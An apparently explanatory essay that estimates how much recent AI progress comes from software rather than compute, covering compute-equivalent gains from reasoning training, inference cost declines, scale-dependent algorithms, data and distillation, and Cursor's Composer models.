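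This complicates measuring the value of an RL recipe. Wu and colleagues doubt that RL could unlock advanced reasoning in a model like GPT-2, from 2019. If they are right, much of the recipe's value comes from the scale of the base model, and the same recipe would have produced a far smaller compute-equivalent gain a few years earlier.

Developers can also improve a base model in ways other than adding pretraining compute. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes research on coverage, the probability that a base model gives to good answers. Coverage affects how well later training works in ways that average loss doesn't capture. A developer might improve it by choosing different pretraining data, without adding chips.

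### What this means for fixed compute

If RL only sharpens what the base model can already do, its gains end when the trained model can do in one attempt what the base model can do in many. That could leave a lot of room for improvement. For all six RL algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared, the trained model's pass@1 was more than 40 percentage points below the base model's pass@256. Better RL software could narrow this gap without new chips, but the gap can be closed only once for each base model. To go further, the developer would need more pretraining compute or more efficient pretraining. A software-only intelligence explosion would still be possible, but sustained progress would have to come mainly from pretraining research.

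If RL extends ability but depends on the base model, pretraining doesn't set a fixed limit. A model could learn to solve problems just beyond its reach, then use its new skills to attempt harder ones. Each round would take compute, but automated researchers could help by writing tasks of the right difficulty, designing partial rewards and making pretraining more efficient. This view fits the evidence best because it allows for RL mostly sharpening existing abilities in mathematics while producing new ones in agents and artificial tasks. Nobody has shown how many such rounds a large model can go through before it needs a better base.

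If RL could replace pretraining, a developer could stop improving its base model and use all its training compute for RL. AlphaZero learned chess and Go entirely by playing against itself. Even a player that moves at random gets useful feedback in these games, because they have few legal moves and a clear result. But a model that wrote random text would practically never produce a correct proof to learn from.

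RL compute can replace pretraining compute only up to a point. In the chess experiments, the estimated best share of compute for RL rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to only 28% for one with 680 million. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) also gives pretraining the largest share, and finds that the best share for RL first rises and then falls as the total budget grows. These results come from small models and a simplified theory, so the percentages may not apply to frontier models. A developer that relied on RL alone would get the shallow slope Ord estimated, without the steeper slope that better pretraining seems to bring.

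## Separating software gains from compute gains

A reasoning model is trained by a different method from its base model, usually with more total compute, and it writes much longer answers. Each of these differences could explain its higher scores. To work out how much of the improvement comes from software, researchers convert the improvement into a common unit and then check how much compute it required, both in training and in use.

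### Compute-equivalent gain

The common unit is the compute-equivalent gain, which Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, defined in four steps. Train a model with compute $C$, without the new technique, and measure its performance. Train another with the same compute and the technique, and call its performance $p^*$. Estimate $C'$, the compute that a model without the technique would need to reach $p^*$. The gain is then

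$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}.$$

The definition assumes that every model makes the best use of its compute. A badly trained comparison model would make the technique look better than it is.

Suppose that, without the technique, models score 40% with 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, 50% with 10²⁵ and 60% with 10²⁶. The technique raises the 10²⁵ model's score to 60%. Reaching that score without it would have taken 10 times as much compute, so the gain is 10 and the improved model's effective compute is 10²⁶ FLOP. If the technique had raised the score only to 55%, the gain would have been √10, or about 3.2, because scores here rise with the logarithm of compute.

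A technique may also use training compute of its own. If this one adds 20% to the training run, the developer has used 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to get a result that would otherwise have taken 10²⁶, so the net saving is a factor of 8.3.

Software progress can also be measured as the rise in capability at a fixed training budget. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses both measures. At a fixed budget, it estimates gains of 0.1 to 1.6 units a year on its own capability scale, with a median of about 0.4. Estimates of the fall in compute needed for a given capability can be even noisier. In an extreme example from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Extended to a full year, that implies a gain of 5¹², or more than 200 million. Epoch AI adds that companies publish too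 little about post-training compute to estimate a reliable trend in post-training software. The best evidence therefore comes from comparing models with and without a single technique.

### Post-training techniques before reasoning models

Davidson and colleagues used published results to estimate the gains from techniques that developers had applied to finished models up to 2023. Most gains were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. The fine-tuning these techniques required typically took less than 1% of the original training compute.

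| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training compute | Inference compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a model to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine (Toolformer) | over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| Fine-tuning on human examples and preferences (InstructGPT) | over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other language tests | about 0.3% | unchanged |
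| Prompting a model to reason step by step | over 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10 times |
| Running a model as an agent that learns from its mistakes (LATS) | over 10 on a programming test | none | about 80 times |
| Generating 100 solutions and picking one with a trained verifier | over 26 on a mathematics test | about 0.05% | 200 times |

Most of these figures are lower bounds. Toolformer has 6.7 billion parameters and outscored GPT-3, which OpenAI trained with about 20 times as much compute, so its gain is more than 20-fold. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and have little confidence in any single estimate. The InstructGPT row shows how narrow a gain can be, so a large figure on one benchmark doesn't mean that a technique is as useful overall as that much extra pretraining.

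The last column matters most for a developer with a fixed stock of chips. The compute-equivalent gain counts only training compute, so a technique that multiplies the compute per answer by 200 can have the same gain as one that leaves it unchanged. Toolformer's improvement is close to a pure software gain, while the verifier's comes largely from using more compute per answer.

### Holding total compute fixed

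A stricter test is whether the improvement would still have appeared if the developer had kept total compute fixed. Leaving experiments aside, total compute over some period is

$$C_{\text{total}} = T + nq,$$

where $T$ is training compute, $n$ the number of answers the model produces and $q$ the compute per answer.

More RL with the same recipe increases $T$, so a developer with a fixed training budget has to take compute from pretraining. Moving from 100 units of pretraining and 1 of RL to 91 and 10 reduces pretraining by 9%. By Ord's exchange rates, the extra RL is worth about 2.2 times as much pretraining, so the net effect is like nearly doubling pretraining compute. This gain requires no extra training compute, but it comes from moving compute to an underused stage rather than from a better method, and it ends once RL compute catches up with pretraining.

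If the same model generates more reasoning tokens per answer, $q$ increases. With ten times as many tokens, a fixed inference budget produces a tenth as many answers. The improvement fails the test for a company that needs as many answers as before, but it may pass for one that would prefer fewer, better answers.

A better recipe that uses the same compute doesn't change any term in the formula, so its whole improvement counts as a software gain. The precision fix in ScaleRL is a nearly pure example.

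The developers of the first reasoning models made all three kinds of change at once and didn't publish results for each separately.

### How much the first reasoning models gained

In August 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI estimated the compute-equivalent gain from moving to reasoning models. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the benchmark scores of ordinary GPT models, plotted against pretraining compute. They then found the compute at which the curve reached the score of a reasoning model such as o1, and divided that amount by the training compute of GPT-4o, the ordinary model that o1 probably started from.

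In the simplest version of such a curve, the log-odds of the score rise by a constant amount $b$ for every tenfold increase in compute. If the ordinary model lies on the curve with score $p$ and the reasoning model scores $p^*$, then

$$\log_{10}\text{CEG} = \frac{1}{b}\left(\ln\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} - \ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right).$$

Going from 50% to 73% raises the log-odds by about 1. With $b = 1$, the gain is 10. It would be 100 with $b = 0.5$ and 3.2 with $b = 2$. A fit to a handful of models can't determine $b$ very precisely, so the estimated gain will have a wide range.

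On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, Ho and Berg found that o1's improvement over GPT-4o was equivalent to increasing pretraining compute about 9 times. They made similar comparisons between other OpenAI models, and between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They also used the hardest level of MATH (school competition problems) and a mock version of AIME. Their central estimate is a gain equivalent to about 10 times the pretraining compute, with plausible values from 1 to 100 times.

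The reasoning models probably took less than 20% more training compute than the ordinary ones. Using that extra compute for the old kind of training would therefore have produced at most a 1.2-fold gain. If the true gain was 10-fold, a factor of more than 8 must come from something else, which is why the step looks like a software breakthrough. Ho and Berg think that, on these benchmarks, it was plausibly a larger breakthrough than the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models.

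Some of the model pairs are guesses. OpenAI may have built o3 on GPT-4.1 rather than GPT-4o, and Ho and Berg treat Claude 3.7 Sonnet as Claude 3.5 Sonnet plus reasoning training because Anthropic described it as an upgraded version. The fitted curve is also biased, because it attributes all of the improvement in later GPT models to compute, even though some of it came from better pretraining methods. This overstates the benefit of extra pretraining compute, so the estimated gain from reasoning may be too low. The larger figures are hypothetical, because there isn't enough text to pretrain a leading model with many orders of magnitude more compute.

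The gain also varied by task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain with its longest thinking budget was four times as high on the mock AIME as on GPQA. About 10% of the benchmarks for which Epoch AI had suitable pairs of models showed essentially no improvement. Reasoning models were barely better at writing fiction or guessing where a photograph was taken. Scores on most of the other benchmarks rose by more than 5 percentage points, but benchmark tasks tend to have checkable answers, which suit this kind of training.

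### Better training or longer answers

Inference compute rose by far more than 20%. With extended thinking switched off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and switching it on multiplied that by another 10 to 20. Because users could choose either setting, they could estimate how much of the improvement depended on length.

Ho and Berg calculated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain over its predecessor with and without extended thinking, then divided one by the other. Training and longer thinking contributed about equally. These gains multiply, so if the total gain were tenfold, each would contribute a factor of about 3.2.

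Ord used the same data and reached a different conclusion. He plotted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score against the number of tokens it wrote, on a logarithmic scale, and the points lay close to a straight line. Extending the line back to the length of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers gives the score the newer model would get with the same number of tokens. Ord credits the difference between the two models' scores at that length to RL, and the rest of the improvement to longer answers.

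| Benchmark | From RL, at equal length | From longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The disagreement comes mainly from the baseline. Ho and Berg credit training with everything Claude 3.7 Sonnet gains while extended thinking is off, including the benefit of writing two to three times as many tokens. They mention this as a source of uncertainty but don't correct for it. On MATH, Ord's line rises 28 points over a roughly thirtyfold increase in length, or 19 points per tenfold increase, so two to three times as many tokens would add 6 to 9 points. Moving those points from length to training raises training's share from 18% to between 35% and 44%, which is most of the way to an even split.

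The split also depends on the units. Ord divides up percentage points, while Ho and Berg divide up multiples of compute, and gaining a percentage point takes more compute near the ends of an S-shaped curve than in the middle. If a model starts at 10% on the mock AIME and gains 4 points from training and then 45 from longer answers, training accounts for 8% of the percentage points but 15% of the rise in log-odds. On a benchmark where scores end up near 90%, converting to log-odds instead increases the share credited to longer answers. Longer answers still accounted for most of the improvement when Ord used S-shaped trend lines.

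Ord's baseline is the right one for the fixed-compute test because it compares the models at equal length. Applying his shares to a total gain of 10 suggests that, at that length, the training was worth a factor of roughly 1.5 on MATH, 2.4 on GPQA and 1.2 on the mock AIME. These estimates mix two kinds of unit and rely on a single pair of models, so they could easily be far off. But they are much closer to an ordinary software improvement than to a breakthrough worth ten times the compute.

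This accounting has a gap because the comparison didn't test Claude 3.5 Sonnet with thirty times as many tokens. If it could have used them as well as its successor did, the 28 points on MATH could be credited to longer answers. If it would have filled them with repetition and gained nothing, all 34 points depended on the training, even though 28 of them also required the extra tokens. Ord says that RL taught the model to use longer reasoning productively, so "from longer answers" doesn't mean that the old model could have gained as much just by writing more.

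### How training affects the use of long answers

Experiments with smaller models show that the ability to benefit from long answers depends heavily on training. Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026), in *Budget Internalization*, took reasoning models with a few billion parameters and gave them further RL with a cap on the length of each rollout. A rollout that reached the cap without an answer scored zero. They then tested the models with both smaller and larger token limits. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that trained with a cap of about 8,000 tokens, the AIME results were:

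| Token limit in the test | Before the extra RL | After the extra RL |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.0% | 1.1% |
| 4,000 | 0.3% | 22.7% |
| 8,000 | 9.2% | 50.4% |
| 16,000 | 34.2% | 56.5% |
| 32,000 | 65.4% | 56.5% |
| 64,000 | 78.8% | 56.5% |

At the limit used in training, the model gained 41 points without any more inference compute. To match that score, the starting model would have needed a limit of about 23,000 tokens (interpolating between the rows), nearly three times the training limit. But a comparison at 64,000 tokens would suggest that training had seriously damaged the model. The pattern was the same in models from Google and Nvidia. The size of the software gain, and even whether there is one, therefore depends on the token limit at which the models are compared.

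Some of the improvement at short lengths comes from the model finishing its answer within the token limit. The starting model reached the 8,000-token limit on 95% of AIME problems. Zavidnyi and colleagues cut off its reasoning at 4,000 tokens and made it answer immediately, with no new training. This raised its AIME accuracy by 9 points, about a quarter of the gain from RL with a 4,000-token cap. On GPQA, it raised accuracy by 56 points. A large gain on science questions at a tight limit can therefore come mainly from the model learning to answer in time.

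The extra RL also brought a clear software gain by reducing the inference compute needed. On GPQA, with a limit of 64,000 tokens, the Qwen model's average answer length fell from 11,150 tokens to 4,560, while its accuracy fell by only 2 points. On a programming benchmark, the average length fell from 38,320 tokens to 8,310, and accuracy fell by 1 point. The same chips could therefore answer two to five times as many of these questions with nearly the same accuracy.

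The drop in the model's AIME performance was hard to reverse. The researchers took the version trained with the 4,000-token cap, removed its final answer, added the word "Wait" and let it continue, up to four times. It wrote about 2,600 more tokens but did no better on AIME. Fine-tuning on artificially shortened reasoning caused the same kind of drop, while fine-tuning on naturally short reasoning did not. So generating more tokens isn't enough to improve a model's answers. The model must also have learned to use the extra tokens, and training that penalises long reasoning can undo that learning.

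### The falling cost of a given capability

Longer answers are a heavy burden only if they stay expensive, and Epoch AI replied to Ord that they don't. Its evidence came from FrontierMath, its own benchmark of difficult mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. Each GPT-5.2 token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. For AI in general, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of a given capability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 a year.

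The fall has several causes. Smaller models catch up with older, larger ones, often by learning from the larger models' reasoning. Developers also train models to reason more concisely, as Anthropic did between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4, and improve the software that runs them. Better chips also help, but a company with a fixed stock of chips wouldn't get that part of the fall.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) tried to isolate how much of the fall in inference costs was due to software. The study multiplied token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark, so the results include the cost of long reasoning. Among models that offered the best score for their price, the cost of a given score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA and 11.7 on the mock AIME. For open-weight models, the figures were 4.6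 and 4.7. Many companies compete to run these models, so their prices should stay close to the cost of running them. Dividing the open-weight figures by the fall in hardware prices, about 1.4-fold a year, gives an estimate of software progress in inference of a little over 3-fold a year on both benchmarks, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8 on GPQA.

Newer estimates of the overall fall are higher. Roodman (2026) found in *The plunging price of thought* that the lowest price of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games had fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) give the example of a 75% score on GPQA, which cost about 30 cents a question with an OpenAI reasoning model in January 2025 and 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna less than 18 months later.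 The price falls 75-fold a year when a score is new, but the rate slows to 4.7-fold after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability, until competition drives the price down. If so, the early price decline overstates the fall in compute.

These trends describe a fixed level of performance, but Gundlach and colleagues found that running the record-holding model on a benchmark became 3 to 18 times as expensive each year. They also compared how fast scores rose with and without an adjustment for the cost of running the model. Among the models with the best score for their price, the adjustment removed about half of the yearly improvement on GPQA, but only 15% on the mock AIME and 19% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software.

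Ord compared two consecutive models by the number of tokens they used, while Gundlach and colleagues compared dozens of models over a year and a half by what those tokens cost. This difference helps explain why the mock AIME result seems to conflict with Ord's, where longer answers supplied 92% of the gain. Tokens became much cheaper over that year and a half, so a later model could write a long answer for the price of an earlier model's short one. A gain that required far more compute when it first appeared can therefore look like software progress a year later. Part of it is software progress, because software is one reason tokens became cheaper.

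The regressions are also fragile. When Gundlach and colleagues looked only at the seven models that had set records on GPQA, adjusting for cost made no difference. A regression on seven points can hardly separate the effects of cost and time when the two rise together.

### Whether learning to think longer is software

The training that makes long answers useful is software, because developers discovered a method that added little to the cost of training. Without it, the extra tokens would probably have helped much less. But the method lets models turn inference compute into better answers, so it resembles a scale-dependent improvement in which the scale is the length of the answer. The new training added 6 points on MATH at the old length and up to 34 points at thirty times that length.

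A developer with a fixed stock of chips benefits from this only if one long answer is more useful than the short answers it replaces. When a program can check the answers, thirty short attempts are a strong alternative to one answer thirty times as long. If a model solves a problem in 10% of short attempts, at least one of thirty will succeed 96% of the time, so the long answer would be a poor use of the chips. If it solves the problem in 1% of attempts, that figure falls to 26%, and at 0.1% it is only 3%. Long answers are therefore most valuable on hard problems and on problems where nobody can easily check the result, as in much of AI research. For such work, switching to longer answers could bring a large gain at fixed total compute.

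Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of research a unit of inference compute produces on tasks AI can already do. Effective compute in this model is efficiency multiplied by the stock of chips, and it represents the supply of automated researchers rather than the amount of training. Longer thinking adds to capability, but each new task takes a lot of compute, so a fixed stock of chips can complete only a limited number. A software-only explosion also needs efficiency to improve quickly, and Tadepalli finds that how quickly it improves is the largest single source of uncertainty about whether an explosion would occur.

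The first step to reasoning models was therefore a large software gain if we count only training compute, so the premise that recent gains came mostly from more compute is wrong about training. If we also count the compute used to run the models, the gain at fixed compute was much smaller on tasks that older models could already do, and the premise is mostly right.

Later software progress can offset the extra inference compute, but how soon depends on which rate applies. If the cost of a given capability falls 13-fold a year, offsetting a thirtyfold increase in answer length takes about 16 months. At the threefold rate that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to software, it takes about three years. Even that rate comes from a period when companies were training ever larger models and using them to teach the small, cheap ones, so a company whose compute had stopped growing might wait longer.

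## Better methods, better data or more scale

The growth of compute may also have inflated estimates of software progress in training. Some improvements help more at larger scale, so their measured gain rises as training runs grow, even if nobody invents anything new. Better data causes a similar problem when a larger model helped produce it, because the usual count leaves out that model's compute.

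### Gains that grow with compute

Suppose a model's loss, or prediction error, falls towards a minimum as training compute $C$ grows. The part above the minimum is $bC^{-\beta}$ with an old method and $aC^{-\alpha}$ with a new one. To match a run that uses the new method, the old method needs $g$ times as much compute, where

$$g(C) = \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{1/\beta} C^{\,\alpha/\beta - 1}.$$

If the two exponents are equal, the compute-equivalent gain $g$ is the same at every scale. If $\alpha$ is 1.4 times $\beta$, the gain grows 6.3-fold with every hundredfold increase in compute.

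Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for gains of this kind by training small language models with older and newer methods. Their most important comparison was between the Transformer and an older design, the long short-term memory network (LSTM). An LSTM reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary, while a Transformer can refer directly to any earlier token. A modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at about 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times as efficient at about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

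The other scale-dependent improvement was a better way to divide compute between model size and training text. A rule from 2020 put too much of any extra compute into larger models. In 2022, the Chinchilla study showed that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues calculated that this correction improved compute efficiency nearly 10-fold at the largest scale they considered.

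They then extended these trends along the actual growth of training compute. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency relative to an LSTM rose 21,400-fold. The switch to the Transformer contributed a factor of 846, the Chinchilla correction nearly 10, and everything else about 2.5. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from 2026, sets this beside the gain with compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP:

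| Training compute | Gain, 2017 to 2025 | Gain per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows as it actually did | 21,400 times | 3.5 times | 7 months |
| Stays at 10¹⁸ FLOP | 155 times | 1.9 times | 13 months |

The second row is uncertain because the paper itself mentions a gain of only 20-fold at 10¹⁸ FLOP, but either figure is far smaller than 21,400.

Most of the gain at fixed compute also comes from the Transformer, which dates from 2017. Gundlach and colleagues reversed four later changes to the design, and efficiency fell by a factor of only 1.33. Separate tests of each change had implied a combined factor of 3.4, so the gains overlapped, much as they did in ScaleRL. Mixture-of-experts designs, which use only some of a model's parameters for each token, add a factor of about 2, according to earlier studies. At small scale, changes to the Transformer therefore improved efficiency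 by a factor of only about 2.7 in eight years.

The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. If a company trained a mixture-of-experts Transformer every year with the same recipe but more compute, its efficiency would appear to improve by 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but not at all relative to an ordinary Transformer, because that gain is always twofold. Someone who compared the models only with an LSTM might conclude that the company's researchers were making steady discoveries.

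The gain from mixture-of-experts may itself depend on scale. Forethought cites two later studies, one that found a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and another a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰. The estimates differ, but in both studies the gain kept growing with compute. If these studies are right, Gundlach and colleagues underestimated how much of the progress depended on scale.

The study's main weakness is its long extrapolation. The Transformers had 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs at most 11 million. Epoch AI points out that the experiments used less than 10¹⁸ FLOP, and less than 10¹⁷ for LSTMs, while the conclusions reach up to 10²³. The two measured gaps between the Transformer and the LSTM imply that the gain grows with compute $C$ roughly as $C^{0.42}$. If the true exponent were 0.35, the gain at 10²³ FLOP would be about a third of the extrapolated value, and if it were 0.49, nearly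 three times that value. Better tuning could also have helped the LSTMs, since researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and far less time on LSTMs.

A revised version of the paper lowers the estimated gain at 2023 compute levels from 6,930-fold to 3,360-fold. Its sensitivity tests give ranges as wide as 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold, but it still attributes 88% of the gain, on a logarithmic scale, to the same two improvements. The evidence that these improvements depend on scale is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular total.

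### Whether reinforcement learning depends on scale

Gundlach and colleagues studied only pretraining, but Forethought thinks it rather likely that reinforcement learning (RL) for reasoning also depends strongly on scale, because it needs occasional successes to reinforce and levels off at lower scores in small models. If so, the tenfold gain that Ho and Berg estimated for the first reasoning models would apply only to base models of about that scale. The gain might be larger on a bigger base model and, as Wu and colleagues suspect, far smaller on a model like GPT-2.

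Forethought finds no conclusive evidence for this. Gundlach and colleagues measured the gain from the Transformer over a wide range of compute, but nobody has done the same for RL. The experiment would be difficult because RL is probably most valuable for its effect on tasks unlike those it trains on, and researchers have no agreed way to measure that effect. The result would also depend on every earlier stage of training, including the choice of data.

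The chess experiments come closest to such a test. Models with more pretraining gained more from each tenfold increase in RL compute, as scale dependence predicts. But the experiments used small models and a single game.

It's also unclear which kind of scale RL needs. The model that Nvidia's researchers improved with ProRL had about 1.5 billion parameters, the same as the largest version of GPT-2, so RL can work on a model of that size. But the newer model had learned from far more text, and better text, than GPT-2 before RL began. If RL needs a lot of pretraining compute, its gain will stop growing when that compute does. If it mainly needs good pretraining data, a developer could keep improving the base model without more chips.

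### How fast software improves

Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) compared 231 language models of different ages and sizes and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell about 3-fold a year. Later estimates are as high as 20-fold. Epoch AI's current best guess is 10-fold a year, counting all training compute, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2-fold and 50-fold.

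The range is wide because companies rarely publish how much compute they used, and because the estimates rely on doubtful assumptions. The 2024 study assumed that all developers had equally good software at any given time. But companies with more compute may also have better software, and anyone comparing their models could then mistake the effect of one for that of the other. Parker Whitfill calculated that this could have made the study's estimated growth rate as much as nine times too high. Training aimed at particular benchmarks may also make progress look faster than it is in ordinary use.

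A rate of 10-fold a year is hard to explain by better model designs. Epoch AI notes that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, which at that rate means a millionfold improvement in efficiency between two models with broadly similar designs. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers explains none of this, because GPT-2 was already a Transformer. Based on the scale-dependence study, the Chinchilla correction and the smaller changes together explain a factor of about 25, which leaves a factor of 40,000 unexplained. Either the rate was much lower in those years, which Epoch AI considers possible, or most of the improvement came from something other than model design.

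### The case for data

In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that data accounts for most of what forecasters usually call "algorithmic progress", meaning whatever AI progress compute doesn't explain. Since GPT-2, developers have moved from barely filtered web pages to heavily processed text, much of it generated by other models to teach particular skills. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, and that Surge AI, which sells training data, has had revenue of more than $1 billion.

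*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on Dwarkesh Patel's website in September 2026, tested this directly. The researchers chose seven published model recipes, from GPT-2 in 2019 to OLMo-2 in 2025, and seven public text collections from the same period. The oldest collection contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The newest came from the whole web, filtered by a program trained to pick pages that improve a model. The researchers trained models on combinations of recipes and collections, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data was worth a 12-fold increase in compute, and better recipes a 3.7-fold increase.

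The study describes the two gains as mostly independent, because adding their separate effects explains 88% of the variation in scores. If they were fully independent, changing both should have brought a 44-fold gain (12 × 3.7). The measured gain was 1.57-fold a year, or only 15-fold over six years. Measured in compute, better data and better recipes therefore seem to overlap a good deal.

The result may not hold for large models. A small model can't learn everything in a large collection, so it benefits from careful selection. A large model can learn more, and filtering too strictly leaves it repeating the same text. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped at small scale but hurt performance with enough compute. The experiment may also understate the value of better recipes, because some of them mainly keep very large runs stable or make them possible. Data could therefore account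 for a much smaller share of the improvement at the largest companies than it did at 10¹⁹ FLOP.

Epoch AI's strongest evidence that better data explains progress at the frontier is that models improved over the year before its essay, although training compute grew little. Better training data and RL environments can explain that improvement more easily than scale-dependent methods, whose gains should have stopped growing as well.

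Progress of this kind looks promising for a developer with a fixed stock of chips. The September study reports Ryan Greenblatt's observation that automated researchers could improve pretraining data by testing different choices and keeping the ones that work. But most of the datasets in the study are selected from the same web archive, which limits the gains from choosing better pages. Further gains require new data, and a growing share of that comes from other models.

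### Compute outside the count

Distillation can make a model look far more efficient than it is. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capability of the language model BERT and took 3% as much compute to train. That makes it about 33 times as efficient as BERT if we count only its own training. But DistilBERT learned from BERT, so producing it also required the compute used to train BERT.

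Let the teacher take 100 units of compute and each student 3, and ignore the small loss in capability. If $k$ students share the cost of the teacher, the gain over training each of them the old way is

$$\frac{100}{3 + 100/k}.$$

| Students | Compute per student, including its share of the teacher | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 103 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 13 | 7.7 |
| 100 | 4 | 25 |
| Teacher not counted | 3 | 33 |

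Distillation saves compute only if the teacher is used to train many student models or the company needed the teacher anyway, and only for capabilities the teacher already has.

Synthetic data hides compute in much the same way, because estimates of software progress normally include only the compute used to train on the data, not the compute used to write it. Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters writes a trillion tokens, and a model with 10 billion parameters then trains on them. The larger model uses 2 FLOP per parameter for each token it writes, or 2 × 10²³ FLOP in total. The smaller model uses 6 FLOP per parameter for each token it trains on, or 6 × 10²² FLOP in total. Writing the data therefore takes more than three times as much compute as training on it, and nearly seven times as much if the developer throws away half the text before training.

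It is hard to say how much this distorts the yearly rates. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, attributes most of the roughly threefold yearly improvement in the efficiency of running models to distillation. But Epoch AI notes that some studies of training efficiency tried to leave out distilled models and still found very fast progress, so hidden compute is unlikely to explain all of the gains. It matters most for estimates based on small models that match last year's large ones, since these are the most likely to have been distilled.

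### Better environments and sudden jumps

RL environments are the form of data that matters most to recent progress. In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), the AI safety research group Redwood Research expects better environments to drive a substantial part of future progress, but at about the usual pace rather than in a sudden jump. People who do expect a jump think companies scaled up RL with poor environments because they couldn't get good ones quickly enough, and that capability will leap once they can.

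Redwood's reason is that the existing trend already includes improvements of this kind. Companies were buying better environments throughout late 2024 and 2025, and progress in that period presumably depended on them. Steady trends in AI come from many separate advances, each of which looks like a breakthrough to the people working on it. A company that now moves more staff to environments takes them from other work that was probably almost as useful. Progress would jump only if environments were a much better investment than everything else and companies had neglected them until now. Redwood saw little public evidence for either.

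Models might also become good enough to build their own environments, which could suddenly accelerate progress. Redwood expected any acceleration to be gradual, because models would help people build mediocre environments long before they could build good ones alone. Cursor's experience fits that expectation so far. Cursor describes a system called autoinstall, in which earlier versions of its Composer model set up coding environments and check that they run, so that later versions can train in them.

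Redwood's cost estimates suggest that there was plenty of room to improve RL environments. Training on one hard programming task might take 100 to 1,000 rollouts at 10 cents to $1 each, or $10 to $1,000 of compute. Spending a similar amount on creating the task would be reasonable. At $1,000 each, a company could buy a million environments for $1 billion. If a company can't buy more chips, spending on environments is one of the few ways left to make its models more capable.

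Redwood also points out that better ways of making data may carry over less well to later models than other software improvements. A set of tasks becomes useless once a model can solve it, whereas a better optimiser continues to save compute. Some of the work on environments therefore has to be redone for each generation of models, though automated researchers might do it cheaply.

### Cursor's Composer models

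Cursor has twice released a new model built on the same base as its predecessor. Comparing the two models in each pair is closer to an experiment than most comparisons between commercial models, because a larger base or another company's pretraining can't explain the difference in performance.

| Comparison | What stayed the same | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Composer 1 to 1.5 | Pretrained model | Over 20 times as much RL, thinking tokens, self-summarisation |
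| Composer 2 to 2.5 | Open-source base, Kimi K2.5 | 25 times as many synthetic tasks, textual feedback, more training |

Cursor announced Composer 1.5 in February 2026 and credited its better reasoning on hard programming tasks to "scaling RL over 20x". The model's post-training compute exceeded its pretraining compute. If the excess was small and almost all post-training compute went to RL, then Composer 1's RL had used about 5% as much compute as pretraining, and the 20-fold increase raised total training compute by a factor of 1.9, from 1.05 to 2 times the pretraining compute.

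By Ord's exchange rates, a 20-fold increase in RL is worth about as much as a 2.7-fold increase in pretraining. The extra RL would still have been worthwhile, but with much less gain for the compute added than in the step from o1 to o3, where a tenfold increase in RL added only about 9% to total training compute. Cursor also had to provide all of the additional compute itself, so its spending on RL rose 20-fold.

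The comparison rules out a better base model as the cause of the improvement, but it doesn't show that compute was the only cause. According to Plushcap's *Introducing Composer 1.5*, a summary of Cursor's announcement, the new model also uses thinking tokens to plan its next steps, and summarises its own work. Both can increase the inference compute per task. Self-summarisation also changes training by letting the model learn from rollouts much longer than its context window, on tasks that need hundreds of actions, as Cassano and Rush explain in *Training Composer for longer horizons*. They also found that better results on hard tasks correlated with more thinking and code exploration.

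An improvement after 20 times as much RL with these changes could therefore have come from the extra training, the new methods or the longer answers. The full procedure certainly used more compute, and a company that couldn't double its total training compute couldn't have repeated all of it.

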